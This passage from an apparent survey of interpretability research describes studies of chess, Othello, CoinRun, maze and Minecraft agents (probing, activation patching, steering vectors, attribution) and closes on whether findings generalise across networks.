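All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Each stage had 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the percentage gains amount to five, three, two and one puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Unlike the experiment with networks, this one had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general.

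In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where a pawn can chase it away, and then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the black king's position, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a pawn like this is a familiar idea, as the researchers note, but combining it with a long-term sacrifice may be new. The novelty filter can't be used to check this, because it compares sets of activations, not what players know.

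The method no longer needs a person to choose the concepts, but it still depends on a lot of prior knowledge. The search needs the exact rules to generate the rejected lines, and an agent without a search has no such lines to compare. The second filter needs a collection of human games. The researchers also used labelled concepts, from Stockfish and from a set of strategy puzzles, to check that their way of finding vectors works and to describe the new concepts in terms such as space and king safety. They assumed that concepts are linear and acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that are not.

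### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

The probe for threatened checkmate suggested that a chess network might look one move ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for information about later moves and tested whether the network uses it. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, again with the search switched off. The network alone plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

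This version of Leela is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A language model has a separate set of activations for each word or piece of a word, and Leela has one for each of the 64 squares, with 768 activations per square in each of its 15 layers. Components called attention heads carry information between squares. A move's final score depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. As in Sokoban, the network's layout suggested where to look, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves at their own squares too.

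Many chess positions don't require any calculation, so the researchers searched for ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each of which has one winning move and comes with the best continuation for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% probability and a much smaller, weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be obvious, meaning that the weaker network gave it at least 50%. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

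In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves, and the question is whether Leela already represents it when choosing the first.

**Swapping activations.** The main tool was activation patching, a kind of intervention that needs no probe. It compares the original position with a corrupted version that differs in one small detail. To make corrupted versions, a program adds or removes a pawn or moves another piece. It keeps a change only if Leela's probability for the winning move falls below 10% while the weak network hardly reacts. The detail should therefore matter to a network that calculates and seem unimportant to a simpler one. The procedure then has four steps:

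1. Run Leela on the original position and note the probability p of the correct move.
2. Run it on the corrupted position and store all the activations.
3. Run it on the original again, but at one square in one layer, replace the activations with the stored ones. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. See how much the probability of the correct move has changed.

If the probability p falls sharply, the activations at that square and layer contained information that Leela needed and that differed between the two positions. The researchers repeated this for every square and layer, measuring the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%.

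In the early layers, the square with the changed detail matters most, because the inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the landing square of the first move matters most, because the network reads off the move's score there. In the layers between, the landing square of the third move has an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowers the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

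This alone would also fit a network that recognises h4 as an important square without working out a sequence of moves, so Jenner and colleagues traced where the information goes next.

When the researchers patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, one head in the twelfth layer had by far the largest effect. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight connected the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting just this weight to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5, equivalent to a probability falling from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

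Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the information that the rook heads carry away from its landing square, except to the square the rook came from. Leela could then still process the move but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, made little difference.

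**Reading the third move.** The researchers also trained a probe. It takes the landing square of the first move as given and scores every other square as a candidate for the third. The score for a square y is

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_1 + c

where h_y and h_1 are the activations at the candidate square and at the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. Because it multiplies two sets of activations, this probe is more powerful than a linear one, and a comparison with an untrained network is essential. It found the right landing square in 92% of the test puzzles, against 15% with a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

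The evidence is stronger for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles and 47% of the unfiltered collection. When the two squares differ, nearly all the effects are weaker, and cutting the single connection in the twelfth layer does less than cutting the other 4,095. That part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

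The researchers claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, and they don't know what algorithm it uses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tested Leela's look-ahead further. Leela's training may have encouraged look-ahead, because the network learned to reproduce the results of an earlier model's search, whereas the Sokoban agent had no search results to learn from.

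The study relies on chess knowledge mostly for the choice of positions and the best lines that came with them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that using a weaker model to find revealing changes to the input could be useful for other networks. This requires a weaker model for the same task and inputs that a program can edit one detail at a time.

### A network that never sees the board

AlphaZero and Leela receive the board position as input, but Othello-GPT has to work it out from a list of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small language model in *Emergent World Representations*. It isn't quite an agent, because it was trained to predict legal moves, good or bad, rather than to win.

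Othello is played with black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Players take turns placing a disc, and each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. Trapped discs change colour but stay on the board. The same disc can change colour many times during a game.

Othello-GPT's only input was the names of squares, such as C5, in the order they were played. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on data that excluded games opening with C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

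A program replayed each game and labelled every square BLACK, WHITE or EMPTY after each move. Probes were then trained on these labels to predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Each layer has 512 activations for each move, and none of them is assigned to a particular square, so the probe for any square has to read all 512.

Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Adding one non-linear layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7%, but on an untrained network it stayed above 25%.

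An intervention showed that the network uses this information. The researchers adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT has a representation of the board that appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

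Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the labels. Instead of BLACK and WHITE, they used MINE for discs of the player whose turn it is and YOURS for the opponent's discs. These are the accuracies they report:

| Labels and type of probe | First layer probed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
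| BLACK, WHITE, EMPTY, linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| BLACK, WHITE, EMPTY, non-linear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| MINE, YOURS, EMPTY, linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did slightly better than the non-linear probe had done with the old ones.

### One position under both labellings

The start of an Othello game shows why the labels matter. The game begins with four discs in the centre, here black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black plays C5 and traps the white disc on D5, which turns black. White replies with E6 and traps the black disc on E5, which turns white. The table shows the labels of four squares after each move.

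| Square | After C5 (White's turn), by colour | After C5, by player | After E6 (Black's turn), by colour | After E6, by player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | BLACK | YOURS | BLACK | MINE |
| E5 | BLACK | YOURS | WHITE | YOURS |
| E4 | WHITE | MINE | WHITE | YOURS |
| E6 | EMPTY | EMPTY | WHITE | YOURS |

When White moves, the disc on C5 keeps its colour, but its second label changes because it is now Black's turn. The disc on E5 changes colour but keeps its second label.

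Suppose the network stores a number m for each occupied square, +1 for MINE and −1 for YOURS, and a number s for the turn, +1 for Black and −1 for White. A linear probe can read MINE or YOURS directly from m. To find the colour, it would have to combine the two numbers:

| Example | m | s | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 after the first move | −1 | −1 | BLACK |
| C5 after the second move | +1 | +1 | BLACK |
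| E4 after the first move | +1 | −1 | WHITE |
| E4 after the second move | −1 | +1 | WHITE |

Over many games, any square will go through all four combinations of m and s. The colour is black when m × s is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can't multiply, so no threshold on its score can separate the two colours, for the same reason that no linear probe could read "same row" from the coin-seeking agent's raw observation. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication, which explains how Li and colleagues got their low error.

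The failed linear probes' results fit this explanation well. About 53% of the squares in their data were empty, and empty squares are easy to detect because emptiness depends only on whether a move has been played there. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the others at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes for colour reached 75% in one study and just under 80% in the other.

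The labels also affect how researchers steer the network. To make it treat the disc on E5 as black after the second move, they push the activations in the MINE direction, because it is Black's turn. Before White's move, making it treat E4 as black would have required the YOURS direction, so a single fixed vector for "black" would be wrong half the time. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's colour by simple vector addition. The network then made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

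Both teams found that the network keeps track of the board. They differed on the form of the representation only because they had chosen different labels for the discs before training their probes. If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes, they might have concluded that the network had no representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The preconception here is that discs should be labelled by colour, which seems obvious to a person looking at the board. A network that instead represents discs as the current player's or the opponent's can use the same calculation on every turn, because Othello's rules are the same for both players.

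The chess studies avoided this problem because the engines' designers built the player's viewpoint into the inputs. The inputs of both AlphaZero and Leela distinguish the player's own pieces from the opponent's, and both programs turn the board to face the player to move. Othello-GPT had to learn such a viewpoint from the move lists, and the researchers then had to discover that it had done so.

Complete labels made new ideas easy to test, since a program could relabel millions of games at once, but researchers still had to work out which labels to try. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) re-examines whether language models trained on Othello games represent the board.

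Even the better labels don't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network doesn't always work out the board first. It may have a shortcut for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing a disc in the activations still changed the predicted moves as expected in these positions, with 0.112 errors per position against 1.988 without the intervention, so the network uses the board there too.

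## Maze, platform-game and Minecraft agents that see pixels

The Sokoban agent's observation already marks which squares hold boxes. An agent that plays from images receives only pixel colours and has to learn that one kind of patch is a coin and another is a saw. The game program still records where every object is, but researchers can't assume that the network represents those positions, so they usually start by finding out which objects it detects.

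In the platform game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. It sees a 64 × 64 image with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. A convolutional network preserves the layout of the image, so its activations correspond to places much as they do in Sokoban. But the view follows the agent, so these are places on the screen, not fixed places in the level. A single image doesn't show motion, so the game paints the agent's speed into the top left corner as two shaded squares.

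In 2020, five researchers published a close study of a CoinRun agent. They made the network easier to study by giving it no memory and 5 convolutional layers instead of 12. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions, along with an estimate of future reward called the value. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, so the value is roughly the probability that it will finish the level, reduced a little for each step of delay.

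### Which activations raise the value

Attribution divides a network's output into shares, one for each part of the input or of a hidden layer. The CoinRun team divided the value among the activations of one hidden layer. A simple way to do this is to multiply each activation by the output's current sensitivity to it, but this fails when an activation has already had its full effect. Suppose a coin detector has the activation a = 2, a buzzsaw detector has b = 1, and the value is

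F = min(a, 1) − 0.5b

A small change in *a* no longer affects *F*, so the simple method gives the coin a share of 0, even though removing the coin would lower the value by 1.

The team therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the sensitivity as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual size. For the coin, the sensitivity is 1 for the first half of this growth and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation gives a share of 1. The buzzsaw's share is −0.5. The two shares add up to 0.5, which equals the difference between the value now and the value with all activations at zero. A positive share means the object raises the value, which is good for the agent, and a negative share means the object lowers it.

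The layer the team studied has 32 channels, each covering a shrunken version of the image. This gives too many attributions to inspect one by one, so the team grouped the channels by non-negative matrix factorisation. They made a table with one row for each position in a few thousand images and one column for each channel. The method finds a few groups of channels and approximates each row as a combination of them. For example, the rows (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) need only two groups, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The first row is one unit of the first group, the second is two units of it, and the third is one unit of the second group. The method requires non-negative entries, but attributions can be negative, so the team put their positive and negative parts in separate rows.

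The researchers then looked at the image patches that activated each group most strongly and named the groups by hand. With four groups, the names were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". The method formed the groups without labels, but naming them required knowing which objects the game contains. Some names for finer groups were guesses, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin group also responded to the white square in the corner that indicates full speed to the right.

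These names let the team explain some odd moments in the agent's play. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching grey-blue agent looked like a buzzsaw.

### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

The team also tested the names by editing the network. If v is the direction in the activations that represents buzzsaws, the matrix

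P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They built P into the weights of the following layer. Each direction lay almost entirely in one channel, so the edit was close to deleting that channel's outgoing weights. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version of the agent failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
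|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly caused the expected failures. Failures from enemies moving right also went up in the third version, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The last row shows the results for complete blindness to buzzsaws, and the edited agent is far from that, so it must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the team's groups missed. The researchers could measure this gap only because they could make buzzsaws invisible in the game itself.

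### The diversity hypothesis

The team found interpretable features almost only in the third of the five convolutional layers, where the network locates objects. CoinRun randomises the layout of its levels but keeps the graphics and rules the same. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction "if and only if ..." at that level.

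Their argument for "only if" is that a network trained on too little variety can memorise its training data instead of learning general features. They meant the "if" less strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

To test the hypothesis, the team varied the number of training levels, using seven different numbers and training two agents for each. Two researchers then judged eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table averages the team's published figures over the two agents, and the feature scores are also averaged over both judges.

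| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Agents trained on more levels had more interpretable features and performed better on new levels. The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and their features focused on irrelevant background objects.

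These ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The judges weren't told the number of levels but could sometimes guess it from the graphs, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The team called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The experiment varied only the number of layouts in one game, so it supports a link between diverse layouts and readable object features but doesn't test the claim about other levels of abstraction. It also can't show whether diversity matters by itself or only because it makes the agent generalise. The team had also tried creating images that maximally activate a neuron, but this produced only clouds of colour. The technique still didn't work after they retrained the agent with randomly generated graphics. They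 took this failure as a sign that the hypothesis might need refining.

If the hypothesis is right, agents from richer environments should be easier to interpret. The hypothesis also matters for how researchers set up experiments. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents using attribution maps and other tools, but each agent interacted with only 10 levels. The CoinRun team's evidence suggests that many of the features of such agents would be hard to read.

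In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to get the coin behaves the same as one that has learned to reach the right-hand end. When another group later placed the coin at random, the CoinRun team's published agent ignored the coin, collecting it only by accident. In the group's own agent, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution once it had moved. The CoinRun team's earlier attributions may have been correct for the levels the team computed them on, but those levels could not show which of the two goals the agent had learned.

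### Finding the cheese in a maze agent

An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The same group produced an example in a maze game from Procgen, a collection of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner and gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

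Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a representation of the cheese in this agent's network, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. They first studied its behaviour. These mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge at exactly one decision square. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, against 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese improved the prediction even when the walking distance was known, although an ideal agent's choice would depend only on walking distance.

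A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations each. The researchers plotted these channels as images for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In 11 of them, they saw a patch of high values that moved with the cheese.

To test whether the agent uses these 11 channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The effect was weaker on a broader measure, which averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. The average change was 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese anywhere, compared with 0.60% and 0.54% for 11 other channels chosen at random. The 11 original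 channels carry the cheese's position along with other information.

The researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, as if the cheese were at the matching place in the maze, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the path to it, so that long paths don't score lower simply for being long. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracks it in other ways.

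### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't require anyone to identify channels. They ran the network on a maze with the mouse at the start, ran it again with the cheese removed, and subtracted:

c = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

Here A is all the activations in the layer, and c is the cheese vector. The researchers then added c to the agent's activations, or subtracted it, while the agent moved through the maze.

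Suppose one activation is 4 with the cheese present and 1 without it, and all others are the same in both runs. The vector is the difference between the runs, so it is 3 for that activation and 0 for the others, and subtracting it brings the activation back to 1. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, the agent behaved just as it did when the researchers hid the cheese, though in a few it didn't.

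Adding the cheese vector had no effect on how likely the agent was to seek the cheese, so the vector does not set how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese. Subtracting it seems to remove cheese at one particular location from what the agent perceives. This also explains why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Otherwise, the subtraction presumably affects the wrong location.

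The researchers made a second vector by altering a maze so that the mouse could reach a square further into the top right corner, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Adding the vector often worked in other mazes too, probably because the corner is always in the same place.

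The study depended on knowing where the cheese had been during training and on being able to move or remove the cheese and rebuild walls. It did not require labelled data or a trained probe. Subtracting activations from two contrasting inputs has since become a common way to steer language models. Turner, who supervised the maze project, and his colleagues applied the method to language models in 2023.

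Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a maze agent from the same family on a smaller scale. When they looked at the channels of the first layer one at a time, they recognised walls, paths and corners but no mouse or cheese. They then built tools that sort positions in the picture into classes by their values in all channels at once. With these tools, they found classes for the mouse and the cheese in the same layer, so that information was spread over several channels.

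The tools stopped giving clear results deeper in the network. In the layer where Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels, Trim and Grayston could not make sense of the classes. This is probably because they sorted the activations for a single maze, whereas Mini and colleagues compared mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Trim and Grayston did remove and move the cheese in behavioural tests, and saw the same pull towards the top right. But they describe only a handful of mazes, and in one the agent left that corner without heading for the cheese, which they couldn't explain.

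### Several goals instead of one

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, looks at whether an agent with several goals has a set of channels for each, using another Procgen maze game, Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks on the way to a gem. The student used a small network modelled on the CoinRun team's and built mazes in which any of the four objects could be placed at the end of the same corridor.

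The same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, and no channel was dedicated to a single object. When the student added one constant to every activation in a layer, the agent often changed its target. In a maze without locks, the unmodified agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, but with 4.8 added in one of the later layers it took the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of cases. It was hard to predict which constant would lead to which object, and vectors like those from the cheese maze worked much less well.

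The student suggests that strongly negative values mark the regions the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects the objects. If so, adding a constant would make an early stage of the game look like a later one. In a separate test, setting the activations for chosen regions to zero made the agent avoid those regions whichever object was there. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers didn't produce separate features for the objects either.

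The method of building special mazes and editing activations thus carried over to a similar-looking game from the same collection, but the finding of dedicated goal channels did not. The change of goals may not be the only cause of this difference, because the Heist network has 5 convolutional layers and the cheese network has 15. Most of the results also come from one stage of one training run.

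Researchers now also use the cheese maze to test training methods. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simplified, fixed-size version in which a program can move the cheese and change the walls.

### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

Minecraft is a three-dimensional world of blocks in which players gather materials and make tools. Video PreTraining (VPT) is an agent with 250 million weights that learned first from 70,000 hours of videos of people playing and then from reinforcement learning. It sees the game from a first-person view and controls a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its task is to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps starting with chopping a tree. It succeeds in about 2% of episodes and gets as far as an iron pickaxe in about 80%.

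Every Minecraft episode takes place in a new world, so researchers can't practically list the states or find every decision point, as they could in the maze. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, faced further difficulties in studying the agent VPT. It picks its actions at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can behave differently each time in an identical situation. Each episode also takes about 15 minutes of processor time. In one test, the agent threw away the logs it needed on the first try, and the researchers had to run more than 500 further episodes before it happened again.

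They regained some control by replaying an episode's recorded images to the network, which gave the same action probabilities every time. They could then change part of the network and see how the probabilities changed. For every image in a 15-second recording, they switched off each of 8,192 attention outputs in turn. Switching off a single output made a meaningful difference only when the agent was uncertain, not when its probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%.

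The researchers also looked at which past images the network uses. VPT's memory holds 128 images, or 6.4 seconds, but making the pickaxe takes three to ten minutes. Its attention goes mostly to the last few images and to some key moments further back, such as a message that it has made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the agent uses these moments to track which part of the task it has reached, but call this speculative. Without its memory, the agent barely managed to chop one log, which shows that it needs the past images but doesn't show what information it takes from them.

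The researchers got their most striking result by building a scene to test whether VPT relied on misleading visual cues, as image networks often do. They put a villager in brown clothes under a tree's leaves and fenced him in with invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched him to death, apparently mistaking him for a tree trunk. It sometimes attacked villagers in ordinary villages too, but those villagers ran away. The researchers found this failure by guessing what might mislead the agent and editing the world to test it, with little help from their analysis of the network's activations.

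They also tried a vector like the maze study's, subtracting the activations for an open field from those for a tree. Adding three times this vector made VPT punch the air, and subtracting it made VPT ignore a tree right in front of it. VPT also lost abilities when the vector was added. One reason could be that a tree and an open field may differ in many ways besides the tree, while the two maze inputs differed only in the cheese.

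Jucys and colleagues did not find a circuit for choosing the next subtask. They also don't know whether their observations would hold for a retrained copy of VPT, and compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". In a brief trial, a related agent, STEVE-1, demolished a village house when told to chop trees, which suggested that this type of mistake may be common.

More recent work looks for goals in agents with other designs. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studies a transformer agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game, and keeps a buffer of past observations. Researchers have also begun to study robots that act on camera images. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this research, which uses either concepts chosen in advance or features learned by sparse autoencoders.

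## What would justify generalising from one agent to others

Finding a cheese detector in one maze agent is not by itself a reason to expect one in another. To extend the finding, researchers need grounds for thinking that the other networks are alike in the relevant way, and they most often appeal to universality.

### Universality and its middle case

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents three claims about neural networks as speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, meaning directions in a layer's activations that respond to something meaningful. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can read as small algorithms. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

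"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors in four image classifiers of different designs, along with detectors for boundaries between coarsely and finely patterned areas. Some simple features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal and says a convincing study would identify several features in many networks and show that similar weights connect them. A correlation between two neurons doesn't show that they are the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs respond to many of the same pictures.

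Olah and colleagues also wrote that if universality held strictly, researchers could catalogue features once, like chemical elements in a periodic table. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important networks. If it were partly true, some lessons would carry over and others would have to be learned again for each network.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found something like the middle case in *A Toy Model of Universality*, using small networks trained on group operations. A group operation combines two elements into a third, as adding hours on a clock does. One way to compute it is to treat each hour as a rotation. If an hour is a turn of 30 degrees, then 5 hours and 9 hours make 150 + 270 = 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Treating an hour as 150 degrees also works and gives a different set of rotations. The networks all used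 solutions from one mathematical family, but which of these a network used, and the order in which it learned them, were arbitrary. The full list of possible solutions was known from mathematics in this case, but nobody has such a list for Sokoban.

It also matters how much networks must have in common for universality to apply. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use a distinction from Bereska and Gavves. Under strong universality, all networks converge on the same basic computations. Under weak universality, features depend on the task, data and architecture, and networks that share these arrive at similar solutions. Ronge and colleagues assumed weak universality without testing it, because they wanted to check claims about a closed language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but could only examine an open one, Llama 3.1 8B.

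An agent's environment determines both its task and its training data. Weak universality therefore gives some reason to expect a second DRC(3,3) network trained on the same Sokoban levels to resemble the first, but no reason to expect an agent trained in another environment to do so. The photographs used to train Olah and colleagues' networks all contain edges and curves, whereas a channel for "a box here will move right" is useful only in environments with boxes to push. The CoinRun team's diversity hypothesis doesn't provide a reason either, because it predicts when features will be readable, not whether two networks will share them.

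### What researchers hoped to learn from small agents

*200 COP in MI*, part of a series of open problems in interpretability that began in December 2022, explains why someone might study small agents. It asks whether agents trained by reinforcement learning model their environment or are "a big bundle of learned heuristics", whether they reason about their own future actions, and whether they represent goals. Much of the discussion about dangerous goal-seeking in AI was speculative or relied on behaviour alone, and the hope was to base it on what happens inside a network. The suggested projects include looking for planning in a small version of Guez and colleagues' agent and explaining a known case of goal misgeneralization. The Sokoban and cheese-maze studies later investigated both topics.

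The post also leaves open whether the lessons transfer, and whether researchers can reverse-engineer such agents at all. For a first attempt, it recommends environments with discrete states and actions, tasks that require knowing only the current state, and the smallest network that works. It warns that some tasks may be too simple to be interesting.

This is sensible advice for getting a first result. But if most researchers follow it, most of the agents they study will operate in small, discrete, fully visible environments, and a pattern those agents share may come from the environments.

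### One network as a sample

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats generalising from one model to others as a sampling problem. He defines a model instance as a network with a particular architecture, initial weights and training data. A study of one instance has a sample size of one, and researchers rarely define the population that instance is supposed to represent. The DRC(3,3) agent, for example, could stand for all DRC(3,3) networks trained on Boxoban, all convolutional agents that play Sokoban, or all model-free agents. Specifying an agent instance also requires more detail than specifying a language model instance, because an agent's training data depends on its own play, and therefore on the environment, the reward and the learning algorithm.

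Trott borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes a single case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. One objection to his project is that interpretability is idiographic, so there is nothing to generalise. He replies that researchers in the field seem to be looking for universal circuits, and that their work would be far more manageable if such circuits existed.

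That reply is about what researchers want, but the laws may not exist. The objection is also right about some of the agent studies. One example can show that model-free agents can plan, and an engineer who wants to know why a particular robot fails needs an account of that robot. Researchers need a law only to predict what an unexamined agent contains. Trott also answers the objection that automated tools will soon map every new network and make extrapolation unnecessary. He argues that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe how the maps resemble each other.

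He proposes five axes along which two networks might correspond. His examples come from language models, but the agent studies provide some too.

| Axis | What the networks have in common | Example from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job, wherever they are | Channels that predict box moves, found in several training runs of the Sokoban network |
| Positional | Where the parts are, in absolute or relative depth | Object features in the third of five layers in CoinRun, and cheese channels about halfway through 15 layers in the maze agent |
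| Developmental | When in training the parts appear | Many chess concepts becoming readable in AlphaZero at around 32,000 steps |
| Relational | How the parts connect to other parts | Sokoban channels for different directions suppressing each other on the same square |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | Othello-GPT representing a disc's owner in a form that a linear probe can read |

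Trott considers shared function the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same. Evidence on the other axes can strengthen that claim or show its limits. For instance, the CoinRun and maze agents both have object features near the middle of their networks, but establishing a rule about relative depth would require many more agents.

To try out the timing and position axes, Trott used a very simple component, the 1-back attention head. Such a head directs its attention from each token (a word or piece of a word) to the token just before it. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that a head sends from token i to token j, its score on a text of n tokens is

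R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

A head with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 on a text of four tokens scores 0.8. Trott computed this score for every head in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released nine training runs, or seeds, for each of four sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. He measured it at 16 points in training, using ten English stories.

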